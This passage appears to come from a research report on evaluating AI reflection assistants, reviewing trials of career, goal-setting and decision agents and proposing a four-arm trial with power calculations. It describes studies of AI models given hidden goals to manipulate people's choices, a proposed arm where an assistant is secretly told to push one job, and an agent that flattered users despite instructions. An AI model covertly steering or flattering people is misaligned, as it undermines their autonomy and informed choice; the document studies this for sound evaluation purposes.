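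The third option is a veto: an assistant passes only if no measure gets worse. A fails because wellbeing fell by 3 points, and B passes. Nobody has to decide how many points of reasoning a point of wellbeing is worth, so the rule suits people who disagree about what makes a preference better. But it can't rank two assistants that both pass.

The veto is also far too strict if applied literally. An assistant that had no effect would show a small fall on each measure about half the time by chance, so it would pass all five only 1 time in 32. Evaluators therefore need a margin, such as allowing a fall of up to 2 points. Choosing the margin and choosing which measures get a veto are both judgements, much like choosing a weight. If low decisional conflict were one of those measures, an assistant that helped people see that a choice was close could fail for doing its job, while a flattering assistant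 might pass easily.

The profile is the safest of the three as the main result, because readers can calculate any index from it but can't recover the five scores from an index. A veto is useful as a warning, since a fall in wellbeing like A's needs explaining even if everything else improved. An index makes sense when someone has to choose a single assistant, provided they set the weights before seeing the results and report how much the weights could change before the ranking reversed. In the invented example, a small change from equal weights would reverse the ranking.

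## What have tests of AI reflection assistants measured, and what did they find?

Researchers have begun to test real AI reflection assistants. They have measured how committed people feel to a career, how much progress they make on their goals, which kinds of words they use and whether they would talk to an AI again. Few of these measures belong to the five families. The most informative test compared an AI agent with a plain form, and the people who used the form ended up slightly more settled than those who used the agent.

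### A career agent against a form

In this trial, which Serena Soh and colleagues ran in 2025 and reported in 2026, young adults in the United States spent four days thinking about their careers. They chose a career goal on the first day, picked an obstacle and a way around it on the second, then planned three steps with dates, and finally imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. About half, chosen at random, did this by chatting with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rest typed answers to nearly the same questions in a survey form. Soh and colleagues ran the trial first with 165 students and then, after rewriting the agent's instructions, with 277 people recruited online, of whom 224 finished.

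*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), an audit of the agent's conversations, reports the trial's results. All four members of the trial team also worked on the audit, so it isn't independent.

Participants answered short daily surveys before and during the programme, and longer questionnaires at the start, at the end and a month later. The daily answers improved in both groups, though mood improved less among people who used the agent. The table gives the differences between the groups in the larger sample. A positive number means agent users scored higher.

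| What participants reported | Agent compared with form (β) | When |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking in depth about their current plan | −0.08 | End |
| Feeling that their commitment is really their own | −0.07 | End |
| Having made a commitment, on two questionnaires | −0.07 and −0.05 | End |
| Sense of purpose and meaning in life | −0.08 | End |
| Doubt about their career | 0.04 | End |
| Flexibility about their career | 0.06 | End |
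| Exploring a wide range of careers | 0.13 | One month later |

β is a standardised regression coefficient, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that readers can compare results from different questionnaires. These coefficients are all small. If the researchers standardised the group variable as well as the scores, a coefficient of −0.08 is a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations. A randomly chosen agent user would then score below a randomly chosen form user about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

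In the larger sample, agent users and form users each wrote about 1,400 words over the four days, so the amount people wrote doesn't explain the gap.

### Is it good to be more flexible?

Soh and colleagues reported that agent users were more flexible and explored more widely, but didn't say whether that was good or bad. They had designed the programme to help people explore careers and then commit to one. Judged by that aim, the agent did worse than the form, but the aim doesn't settle what makes a preference better.

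Suppose Maya plans to be a nurse when she starts the programme, mainly because her mother is one. After four days with the agent, she is less committed, has more doubts and wants to look into teaching. If she has noticed that nursing was never her own idea, her preference has probably improved. If she still has good reasons for nursing but feels worn down by questions, it has probably got worse. Her scores on the career questionnaires could be the same in both cases.

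The form users' results are just as ambiguous. Their firmer commitment could come from thinking a plan through, or from writing it down four days in a row with nobody to question it. To tell which, a researcher would need to know, for example, whether people had their facts right or had favoured the plan for reasons they would reject.

The accounts of a better preference described earlier also lead to different conclusions about this trial. If a better preference is one that the person endorses, the agent did slightly worse than the form, since its users felt less that their commitments were their own. On the process account, the results are mixed, because agent users thought less deeply about their current plan but looked at a wider range of others. Their lower sense of purpose is the easiest result to interpret, since hardly anyone wants less of it, but someone who has just started to question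 a plan may feel aimless for a while and be better off for it. The trial is decent evidence that a conversation with this agent leaves people slightly less settled than a form does, but it doesn't show whether their preferences were better or worse.

### Surer in conversation, more doubtful afterwards

Nepal and colleagues analyzed all 17,930 messages that the agent and 185 participants exchanged. Two people coded a sample, and language models that agreed closely enough with them coded the rest. Among other things, the coders rated how certain each participant's wording was, from 1 (a hedged maybe) to 5 (an unqualified plan).

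In the larger sample, the average rating rose from 4.11 in the first message of a session to 4.32 in the last. Certainty rose in 36% of sessions and fell in 24%. From the transcripts alone, an evaluator would conclude that the agent helps people make up their minds, but the questionnaires alone would support the opposite conclusion.

Both results can be true because they concern different things. Someone can be sure that she will email a nursing school on Friday and still doubt that she wants to be a nurse. The sessions also led up to a decision, so participants would probably sound surer by the end whatever they thought. The ratings have no comparison group, since form users had no conversation to rate. Nepal and colleagues could compare only the short reflections that people in both groups wrote after each activity. Hedging words were about equally common in both groups' reflections, at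 roughly half a word per hundred.

The changes within sessions may also explain an odd result of the original trial. Soh and colleagues counted words across everything each person wrote and found that agent users sounded both more tentative and more certain than form users (β = 0.19 for each). Nepal and colleagues suggest, only as an interpretation that fits both sets of results, that people wavered in the middle of a conversation and settled by the end, so a total count picked up both.

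### Being asked again to decide

The script required a decision in each activity, such as which obstacle to work on. The form had one prompt for each decision. In the larger sample, the agent asked for a decision about ten times per person, and often asked again if the person hesitated.

People answered 1,145 requests, and about 15% of the answers were something other than a decision, such as a wish to combine two options. The agent almost always asked again, and just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. The average certainty of these commitments was 3.82, about half a point lower than that of other commitments. In one exchange in nine, the person talked about obstacles or frustration instead.

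Nepal and colleagues then tested whether the agent's behaviour predicted how people felt at the end. They ran 32 tests on the 107 agent users with complete data, and one result remained significant after correction for multiple testing. People who had received more requests to decide reported more doubt about their careers (β = 0.25, 95% CI 0.14 to 0.36), even after adjustment for initial doubt, age and gender. This coefficient is much larger than those in the table, but it compares agent users with one another, so it doesn't measure how much the agent added to doubt overall.

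Nobody assigned the requests at random, and the agent repeats them when a participant hesitates. Suppose a participant hears on the second day that her local hospital is cutting jobs. She hesitates over every question, so the agent keeps asking, and at the end she reports more doubt. The news would account for both the repeated requests and the added doubt. Adjusting for her doubt at the start wouldn't correct for this, because the news came later.

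Other checks are mixed. The link weakened to 0.13 when Nepal and colleagues left out the planning day, which had the most requests. In the smaller student sample, the link was in the same direction but wasn't significant (β = 0.10). Before opening the relevant data, they had also predicted in writing that people who received more requests would have more career options still open and would feel more torn by other people's advice. The data supported neither prediction. The number of requests also didn't predict any outcome a month later. Nepal and colleagues call pressure to decide the best-supported explanation, not a proven cause. That seems fair, and an experiment could test the explanation by randomly varying how often the agent repeats a request.

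The agent's flattery, by contrast, was not linked to any outcome. The agent praised people in about half of its messages, despite instructions not to be overly agreeable, and challenged them in about 1%. People with more doubt received more praise, but praise no longer predicted doubt once the researchers accounted for how doubtful people had been at the start. Every participant received some praise, so we can't tell from the data how people would have fared without any.

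### Progress, and whether the goals fit

An assistant might help people act on a preference without improving it. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals in one of three ways. One group only typed in their goals. A second group first answered written questions about their background, priorities and what energised them, and checked whether they wanted each goal or only felt they should. A third group discussed much the same topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

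Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The analysis includes the 323 people who passed the attention checks and came back, and dropout was similar in all three groups. The average ratings were 3.02 for people with no support, 3.34 for those given the written questions and 3.45 for those who used the AI.

The AI group did better than the group with no support by 0.33 standard deviations (*d* = 0.33), but not significantly better than the group that answered written questions (*d* = 0.08). With about 110 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 0.38 or more, so it may have missed a small advantage for the AI. Still, this trial gives a careers service that already uses a good form little reason to replace it.

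Self-concordance was this trial's closest measure of preference quality. It is how far people pursue a goal because they enjoy or value it rather than out of guilt or pressure. It resembles values-choice congruence, except that people rate the fit themselves. Neither the AI nor the written questions changed it, and it hardly correlated with progress (*r* = −0.07).

So an evaluator can't use progress as a stand-in for fit. Ruth could make good progress towards a promotion that she wants only because her father asks about it every Sunday. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that self-concordance didn't change because everyone had picked their own goals, or that it matters more over months than over two weeks. They found that people whose goals felt more their own after two weeks had made more progress by then. But making progress on a goal may make it feel more like one's own, just as the students'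 ratings drifted towards the job they had chosen.

The AI did increase accountability, the feeling of having to answer to someone for one's progress, compared with the written questions (*d* = 0.43) and with no support (*d* = 0.68). To see whether this explained the difference in progress, Schimpf and colleagues multiplied the AI's effect on accountability by the link between accountability and progress. Compared with the written questions, the AI's effect through accountability was 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, and its remaining effect was about zero (−0.03).

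This suggests that the AI's advantage over the form came from accountability, but the evidence is weak. The whole advantage was 0.11 points, which could be chance, and the effect through accountability wasn't significant when the researchers compared the AI with no support. They also didn't assign accountability at random. People rated it right after setting their goals, in the same session in which they rated how likely they were to recommend the tool. The two ratings correlated at 0.50, so the accountability ratings may partly reflect how much people liked Leon. People also reported their own progress, and those who felt accountable may have claimed more progress without making more.

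In both trials, the AI gave people a conversation partner that seemed to be waiting for an answer. This may have helped people act in the goal-setting trial and made them doubt in the career trial. Whether a researcher recommended more or less of it would depend on whether they measured only action or only doubt.

### Agents that look for gaps in people's thinking

Two other studies are about the reflection itself. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built an agent meant to stop people dwelling on only one side of a decision. It classifies each thought as internal (feelings and values), external (circumstances and other people) or experiential (past events). Each category's score is the number of thoughts in it plus the number of times the person has elaborated on them.

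Suppose Ruth writes about pay and travel and adds three remarks explaining them, so her external score is 5. If she says once that the consultancy excites her and never mentions a previous job, her internal score is 1 and her experiential score is 0. The agent can then ask about her past experience or ask her to say more about the excitement.

Tarvirdians and colleagues recruited 128 people who were making a big decision, such as buying a home or leaving a job. Each person wrote down their thoughts alone and then talked to one of two agents for at least ten turns. The comparison agent used the same language model as the other agent and had instructions to broaden and deepen people's thinking, but it didn't keep scores. Nobody had to reach a decision, so the researchers couldn't measure congruence, stability or regret.

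Software counted words associated with analytical, emotional and intuitive thinking. People who talked to the score-keeping agent used fewer analytical words than the comparison group (*d* = −0.51) and more emotional (*d* = 0.35) and intuitive ones (*d* = 0.24). Among those who talked to this agent, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the comparison group. The two groups were about equally likely to say that the questions had helped them elaborate on their thoughts.

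The word counts are weak evidence that anyone thought better, because they partly reflect the questions people were asked. Past-tense verbs counted as a sign of intuition, but the score-keeping agent had a stock of questions about past experiences, which people will answer in the past tense. It also had a question about the emotions that the decision brings up. The results therefore show that the agent got people to talk about the things it was designed to ask about. This is necessary for the agent to be useful, but it is far from showing that people's preferences improved.

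Tarvirdians and colleagues also argue that their agent preserved each person's dominant style of thinking, while the comparison agent pushed everyone towards analysis. They tested this by grouping people by the words they had used when writing alone. But people whose writing had been unusually emotional used far fewer emotional words afterwards with either agent (*d* = −1.14 in both cases). People selected for an extreme first score tend to score closer to the average the second time, so some of these changes would probably have appeared without any agent.

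In a follow-up study, *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026), the agent paused whenever it would normally have changed the subject. It described a pattern it had noticed, such as a lot of attention to feelings and little to practical matters, then asked whether the person recognised the pattern, why it might be there and what they wanted to explore next. The study had 62 participants and 232 pauses.

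People usually recognised the pattern but gave very different reasons for it. In 28% of the pauses they said they had deliberately focused on one side because it mattered most. In 20% they described a personal tendency, such as rationalising bad feelings instead of facing them, and in 7% they couldn't say why. In 19 pauses the agent had seen much the same pattern, but people's reasons fell into eight of the researchers' nine categories.

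This is a problem for anyone who scores reasoning from a transcript. A scorer who marks Ruth down for never mentioning her feelings about the consultancy assumes she overlooked them, but she may have decided they don't matter much. Asking her would help, though the choice blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely give reasons for choices they never made. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel raise the same worry about their participants' explanations.

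They also report that people moved to a side of the decision other than the one that had dominated in 74% of the cases where the conversation continued, and credit the agent's observation with influencing this. If the agent offered all three categories each time, a person choosing at random would move away from the dominant one 67% of the time, so the 74% may be little better than chance. The study had no comparison group to show what people would have done without the observation.

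They don't claim that the agent improves decisions. They think nobody can judge the quality of a big life decision after one session, because its results take months or years to appear, so evaluators would have to measure the process instead.

### Help with a plan or a ready-made answer

Researchers can avoid the wait by giving participants a goal, as in the experiments with payoff cards. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, asked 21 people to invest on behalf of a cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. Participants traded exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, on a simulated platform. Each person used two AI assistants in random order. One recommended trades, and the other asked for the person's plan first and then commented on its risks and gaps.

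More participants felt confident in their decisions after using the recommending assistant (18 of 21) than after using the one that commented on their plans (14 of 21). But after the researchers showed them how the portfolio had performed over the next two years, more were satisfied with the decisions based on their own plans (14) than with those they had made using recommendations (9).

The satisfaction ratings may reflect luck, since the researchers invented the prices and a satisfied participant may just have bought something that did well in the story.

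Spreading money across countries is a more objective measure, since the imaginary client wanted diversification. People added an average of 3.0 countries with the assistant that commented on plans and 2.3 with the one that recommended trades, but the changes varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.9 and 4.2 respectively. People spread money across industries slightly better with the recommending assistant. With 21 people, these results aren't enough to say which assistant led to better portfolios, and Reicherts and colleagues report only descriptive figures, without significance tests.

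The study shows how people used the two assistants but, like the payoff cards, it can't show whether either one helps people work out what they want. The recommending assistant had suggested 45% of the trades people made with it. With the assistant that commented on people's plans, 23% of trades weren't in the original plan. People also took about twice as long with this assistant, mostly because they had to write a plan. Some of that time may have been useful thinking that a plain form could have prompted too.

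### A conversation that changes whom people want to talk to

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied conversations about emotions, not decisions, but their experiments are relevant because they measured a preference before and after a conversation with an AI. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their choice.

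People rated the AI above the human only if they had asked for an AI. A language model scored the AI's messages for empathy, and the scores did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and people who hadn't, so better treatment doesn't explain the higher ratings. Ratings of an assistant therefore partly reflect what people thought of AI beforehand. If a careers service tests a reflection assistant only on clients who volunteer to use one, it will probably overestimate how much other clients would like it.

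Afterwards, 70.1% of people who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The gap also appeared among people who had asked to talk to a person, so even a conversation they hadn't chosen influenced what they wanted later.

However, most of the difference between the groups seems to come from people who found a stranger better company than they had expected. Based on the group sizes that Shi and colleagues report, about 68% of the AI group had preferred an AI before the conversation, so that share rose by only two or three percentage points. In the human group, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. After talking to a stranger, participants also rated humans as much less judgmental than before.

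A longer study is better evidence that AI conversations themselves can change preferences. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The study had no group without AI. Among people assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell by about ten points. Among those assigned impersonal topics, the share who would choose an AI barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%.

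Someone who holds that better preferences come from fuller information could call this change an improvement, because people had found out what talking to an AI is like. In the shorter experiments, those who tried it rated its emotional support higher than they had expected. But people in the 28-day study found out only about the AI, and they might have come to like a good human listener just as much if they had talked to one every day. They could also have been getting used to what was available. Shi and colleagues leave to later research whether people then turn to humans less in real life and whether that affects their wellbeing. People's wish to use a reflection assistant again is therefore poor evidence that it helped them, since daily use can produce that wish.

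### Comparing an AI's influence with a public discussion

None of these studies has a standard for the direction in which people's views should move. DeliberationBench, a benchmark for AI models' influence on people's opinions, uses deliberative polls as such a standard. In these polls, organisers ask people for their views before and after briefings and discussion. Any shift shows where people tend to end up once they have learned more and heard one another out. DeliberationBench compares that shift with the one that follows a conversation with an AI.

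An invented example shows how this might work. Each number is the change in support, in percentage points.

| Proposal | After a deliberative poll | After talking to model X | After talking to model Y | After talking to model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bus lanes | 10 | 8 | −2 | 30 |
| A cut in property tax | −5 | −4 | 6 | −15 |
| Longer library hours | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Model X moves people in much the same way as the discussion does, and model Y mostly doesn't. Model Z always moves them in the same direction as the poll, but three times as far. Its shifts correlate perfectly with the poll's, so an evaluator who looked only at the correlation would rate it the best of the three, but someone worried about manipulation would probably rate it the worst.

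One advantage of this approach is that an evaluator can use it without deciding whether bus lanes are a good idea. It also distinguishes between kinds of influence, which a study that measures only how much an AI changes people's views cannot do.

The main objection is that the poll is itself a contested standard. Its organisers choose the briefing material and the experts. Participants may follow whoever speaks most confidently, and people who give up their time for such an event may differ from those who don't. Even a perfectly run poll shows only what people think after discussion, and someone who believes a policy is unjust has no reason to change her mind just because well-briefed participants came to support it.

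An AI and a poll may also move people in the same direction because the model and the poll's briefing share a slant. Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it by the sort of people who write policy briefings. Agreement caused by a shared slant would look like good influence, much as an artifact of preparing bacteria for electron microscopy, the mesosome, looked to biologists like a real cell structure.

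Defenders can reply that a deliberative poll at least has a public procedure, so critics can examine the briefings and object to them. That makes the poll a reasonable way to detect a model that moves people in a direction open discussion never would. It is weaker evidence that a model's influence is good, because that conclusion requires people to accept the poll as a guide to better opinions.

The method also doesn't transfer easily to personal decisions. A poll measures the average shift among people who discuss a shared question, but Ruth is deciding about her own evenings and salary. A researcher could brief fifty accountants with similar offers and let them talk to each other. If most of them moved towards the job closer to home, we would learn something about accountants, but not which job Ruth should want.

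### How the studies cover the five families

The table lists what researchers measured from each family in each study of an AI system, and how and when they measured it. "Related" marks a measure that is close to the family but doesn't quite belong to it. None of the researchers asked participants whether they regretted a decision or sampled how they felt at random moments of the day. Only the career trial followed people for longer than four weeks after the first conversation.

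| Study | Values-choice congruence | Stability | Regret | Reasoning quality | Experienced wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career trial by Soh and colleagues, with the audit by Nepal and colleagues | Not measured | Related: questionnaires on commitment before, after and a month later | Not measured | Related: ratings of insight and certainty in the transcripts, during the sessions | Related: daily mood ratings, and sense of purpose at the end |
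| Goal-setting trial by Schimpf and colleagues | Related: people's own ratings of how well their goals fit them, on the day and two weeks later | Related: self-rated commitment to the goals, at the same times | Not measured | Related: how specific the goals were, coded by a language model | Not measured |
| Score-keeping agent (*Reflecti-Mate*), Tarvirdians and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Related: word counts and ratings of the agent's questions, in the same session | Not measured |
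| Agent that pauses to ask why, Tarvirdians and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Related: people's explanations of what they had focused on, during the session | Not measured |
| Investment study by Reicherts and colleagues | Related: how well the portfolio met a goal that the researchers had set, after each round | Not measured | Related: satisfaction after seeing the results, in the same session | Related: how informed people felt, after each round | Not measured |
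| Emotional support studies by Shi and colleagues | Not measured | Yes: choice of an AI or a human, before and after a five-minute chat or 28 days apart | Not measured | Not measured | Related: enjoyment of the chat, straight afterwards |

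## What would a credible evaluation of a reflection assistant require?

The trials described so far mostly left out regret and values-choice congruence. A research team could measure both using real decisions like Ruth's. It could, for example, recruit people who have two written job offers and at least two weeks to reply.

### A claim that could fail

The team should write down its claim before recruiting anyone. "The assistant improves people's preferences" is too vague, because almost any result could be made to fit it. A testable version would be that, after learning what influenced their preference, people who talked to the assistant for forty minutes stand by it more firmly than people who answered the same questions on a form.

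To test this, the team ends each session with a short factual note about what influenced the person, like the one suggested earlier for Ruth. Each person then rates from 0 to 10 how far they stand by their preference, and can change the preference. The claim relies on the endorsement account, under which a preference is better if the person later approves of it, and adds the condition that they know how they came to hold it. A hedonist would reject that account and test a different claim, with mood as the main outcome. The team can't settle this dispute, but it can state which account it has chosen.

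The team should also list the results that would count against the claim. The claim would lose support if people who used the assistant stood by their preferences no more firmly than people who used the form, or if people whom an assistant deliberately pushed towards one job stood by theirs just as firmly as the reflection assistant's users. It would also lose support if the reflection assistant's users knew less about the two offers afterwards or felt clearly worse in the following months. The team then preregisters the claim by publishing it with the analysis plan before collecting any data.

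### Four arms

The team assigns people at random to one of four groups, or arms: the assistant, a matched reflection control, no support, and persuasion.

The matched reflection control is a written form with the assistant's questions in the same order. Comparing it with the assistant shows whether the conversation adds anything to the questions. The evaluation should let people finish the form when they are ready and record how long they take. Schimpf and colleagues set a 20-minute minimum for their written questions, and 53 of the 84 people who abandoned the first session were in the written group. If impatient people leave only one arm, the arms are no longer comparable.

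The arm with no support shows whether either kind of reflection is better than letting time pass. These participants still fill in the questionnaires, which will make them reflect a little, so the other arms' gains may look slightly smaller than they are.

In the persuasion arm, people talk to an assistant with the same name, manner and underlying model, but the team has secretly instructed it to push one of the two jobs. The team picks that job at random for each person, so the push is unrelated to which job would suit them. The assistant may make only true statements and use only the facts about the offers that the person has given it. At the end of the session, the team tells everyone in this arm what the assistant was trying to do. This debriefing replaces the note.

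A hidden goal may be enough to change people's minds, even without manipulative tactics. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some read cards that favoured one side of a question about public policy, investment or food supplements. Others discussed the question with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told one version of the model to use tactics such as guilt and false urgency, and told the other not to deceive people. In the policy conversations, the first version used such tactics in 30.3% of replies and the second in 8.8%, but both changed people's minds about equally often, and more often than the cards did.

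In the conversations about supplements, however, only the version with manipulative tactics made people switch sides more often than the cards did. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A persuasion result from one subject or country may not hold in another, so a team has to run the persuasion arm on job choices, with the people it wants to study.

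### Predictions to publish in advance

The table shows what the team might predict if its claim is true. Each entry compares an arm with the no-support arm. "Same day" means before the note or debriefing, except for the main outcome.

| Measure | When | Form | Assistant | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome: stands by the preference after the note | Same day | Higher | Higher than form | Lower |
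| Congruence: choice fits values stated before the session | Same day | No prediction | No prediction | Lower |
| Congruence: choice fits values stated after the session | Same day | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Stability: same choice when the offers are described in a different order | Same day | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Stability: same choice in a second interview | Three weeks | Higher | Higher than form | Not tested |
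| Regret: Decision Regret Scale | Three and nine months | Lower | Lower than form | Not tested |
| Regret: has left the job or is applying elsewhere | Nine months | Less often | Less often than form | Not tested |
| Reasoning: quiz on the two offers | Same day | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | No change |
| Reasoning: blind rating of written reasons | Same day | Higher | Higher than form | Lower |
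| Wellbeing: mood at random moments | Three and nine months | No worse | No worse | Not tested |
| Wellbeing: a friend's rating of the person's mood | Three and nine months | No worse | No worse | Not tested |
| Feeling sure | Same day | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The team does not predict how well people's choices will fit their earlier values after reflection, because reflection may change those values for good reasons. But it expects persuasion to reduce this fit, since a random push will lead some people away from what they care about.

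A measure that improves as much under persuasion as under reflection cannot count as evidence of quality. Reflection here should mean the form rather than the assistant, because it would be circular to judge the assistant by measures chosen using its own results.

Suppose the rating of written reasons rises by 0.30 standard deviations with the form and 0.02 with persuasion, while feeling sure rises by 0.25 with the form and 0.40 with persuasion. The team keeps the rating of reasons and drops feeling sure. If a measure rises by 0.20 with the form and 0.15 with persuasion, the difference may be chance, so the team should drop it too unless the trial is large enough to show that the form's gain is bigger. The team can still report a dropped measure as a description of how people felt.

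Helpfulness ratings would probably fail this test. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 233 people to decide what to do in invented situations, some about purchases and some about emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. In the emotional situations, people who talked to an agent with a hidden harmful goal moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases, compared with 12.8% for people who talked to a neutral agent. Yet the two groups were about equally likely to find their agent helpful (86.4% and 87.1%).

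According to the table, persuasion should make people feel surer, so the team can use that feeling to check that the persuasion worked. If people in the persuasion arm choose the job the assistant pushed no more often than chance and feel no surer than people without support, the push was too weak to disqualify anything. Before the debriefing, the team should also ask these people what they think the assistant was trying to achieve, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) did. Someone who saw through the push may have resisted it for that reason.

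### Collecting the measures

The team measures each family by at least two methods and, where possible, on at least three occasions: before the session, just after it and months later. The team can measure regret only later, but people can rate their values each time. As a second method for values, the team can ask people to choose between pairs of invented jobs, such as one with more pay and one with shorter hours, and estimate from their choices how much weight they give each feature. The first round should come before anyone discusses the real offers, because stated values can drift towards a favoured job even before people have chosen it.

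The later rounds are needed because short-term and long-term effects can differ. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI models adjusted to seek or avoid a relationship with the user. People felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment with the relationship-seeking models, but after a month their emotional and social health was no better.

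Coders who rate people's reasons shouldn't know which arm each person was in. They can't be blind if they read transcripts, because only two of the four arms have conversations. Everyone should instead write a short statement about which job they want and why, and a research assistant should remove any mention of a chat or a form before the coders see it. The coders can then guess each person's arm, and if they are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed. The statement should be compulsory, because missing texts are rarely spread evenly across arms. In the trial by Schimpf and colleagues, 31 people wrote down no goals, 24 of them in the group without support and none in the AI group.

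A language model can do most of the coding if it agrees with human coders nearly as well as they agree with each other, which is the rule Nepal and colleagues used. Their two coders agreed well on most categories but poorly on whether the agent had challenged the participant (κ = 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judging whether someone has seriously weighed a drawback may be just as hard. The coding model should come from a different developer than the assistant, because a model might favour its own style of wording. Schimpf and colleagues used a Claude model to rate how specific people's goals were, without telling it which group they came from, but the coach was also a Claude model.

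The choices should also have real consequences. Akbulut and colleagues let people give up part of their bonus to support a cause, but invented the organisations that would receive it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people signed real petitions during the study. People weighing job offers already face a real choice, and with their permission the team can check which contract they signed. Kohler (2026), in *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?*, plans to use Danish national records to see which degrees applicants choose after AI guidance and whether they drop out.

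### Informing or persuading: the Kenyan trial

The persuasion arm can't test the measures taken months later, because the team debriefs participants the same day. If the debriefing works, their regret after nine months will show little about how persuasion affects regret. Delaying the debriefing would mean that people accept jobs under the influence of persuasion they didn't know about.

Pushing people openly would avoid this problem. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) describes an ongoing trial that randomly assigned about 4,000 young jobseekers to a human mentor, an AI tool called Compass, both or neither. Compass asks people about their skills and preferences and recommends jobs. Half of its users stop there, while the other half also have a conversation that helps them plan and encourages them to act. Both groups get the same recommendation and facts, the AI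 has instructions to be truthful and respect people's autonomy, and the mentors don't know who had the extra conversation. Because the design involves no deception, Baier can follow everyone for six to nine months.

Baier uses regret and persistence together to tell whether guidance informs people or persuades them. If the guidance informs people, they should know more at first and later stay in jobs that suit them. If it persuades them, they should follow the advice and try harder at first, but then regret it more and persist less.

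Neither regret nor persistence would be enough alone. Someone may stay in the wrong job because there is no other work, or leave a good one because a better one came up. These circumstances are less likely to explain high regret together with an early exit. But the test can miss lasting persuasion, because people who were talked into a job may settle in, feel no regret and stay. So a rise in regret with a fall in persistence is good evidence of persuasion, but its absence is only weak evidence that people were well informed.

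One of Baier's main outcomes measures how well a person's job fits the preferences they stated before the guidance. This is a sensible check on a tool that matches people to jobs, because the tool can't raise the score by changing what people want. It is too strict for a reflection assistant, which may change those preferences for the better. By Ruth's original ratings, taking the transport job would count as a mistake. A team testing a reflection assistant should calculate the job's fit with both the old and the new values, and look closely at people for whom the two results disagree. The Kenyan trial also has no group that answers the same questions on a written form, so it can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of answering its questions.

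Baier registered her plan in June 2026 and has since revised it. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of economists' trials, keeps both versions. The first listed an index of regret about the recommendation and a test of whether people made the same choices when asked again. The August version still describes the reasoning about regret and persistence, but its public list of outcomes includes neither measure. The full analysis plan, which isn't public, may still include them. Plans often change for good reasons, and Baier made this change before the final survey. Still, a team that wants readers to trust a regret test should put the exact questions in the public plan.

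### How many people

The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference the team wants to detect. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference that exists, with a two-sided 5% test, meaning a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't. For two arms of equal size:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the arms in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The team needs about 392 people per arm if *d* is 0.2 and about 1,570 if *d* is 0.1, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample.

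These are the numbers needed at the end, so the team has to recruit more people to allow for dropout. Schimpf and colleagues could analyse only 62.5% of the people they had assigned after two weeks. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of users of the chatbot service Character.AI, 37.1% of participants came back after about a year. The table shows how many people each arm would have to start with if dropout matched those studies.

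| Difference (*d*) | Needed at the end, per arm | To recruit, if 62.5% remain | To recruit, if 37.1% remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 630 | 1,060 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,510 | 4,230 |
| 0.08 | 2,450 | 3,920 | 6,610 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 10,050 | 16,900 |

Recruiting more people makes up for the number who drop out but doesn't correct for who they are. If people who are unhappy in their new job ignore the nine-month survey, the trial will underestimate regret, however large it is. *Living with AI Companions* used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results for it. The correction works best with a factor that affects whether people return but not how they feel. The team could create one by offering some people, chosen at random, a larger payment for the last survey.

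The effects seen so far are at the small end of the table. Schimpf and colleagues' AI coach beat their written questions by 0.08, and reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 9,800 people finishing a four-arm trial. In the career trial that Nepal and colleagues audited, the agent and the form probably differed by no more than about 0.16 on most measures. Detecting a difference of 0.16 would take roughly 610 people per arm at the end, and neither of that trial's two studies was nearly that large. When a small trial does find a significant difference, the estimate tends to be too large, because only an unusually large result passes the test.

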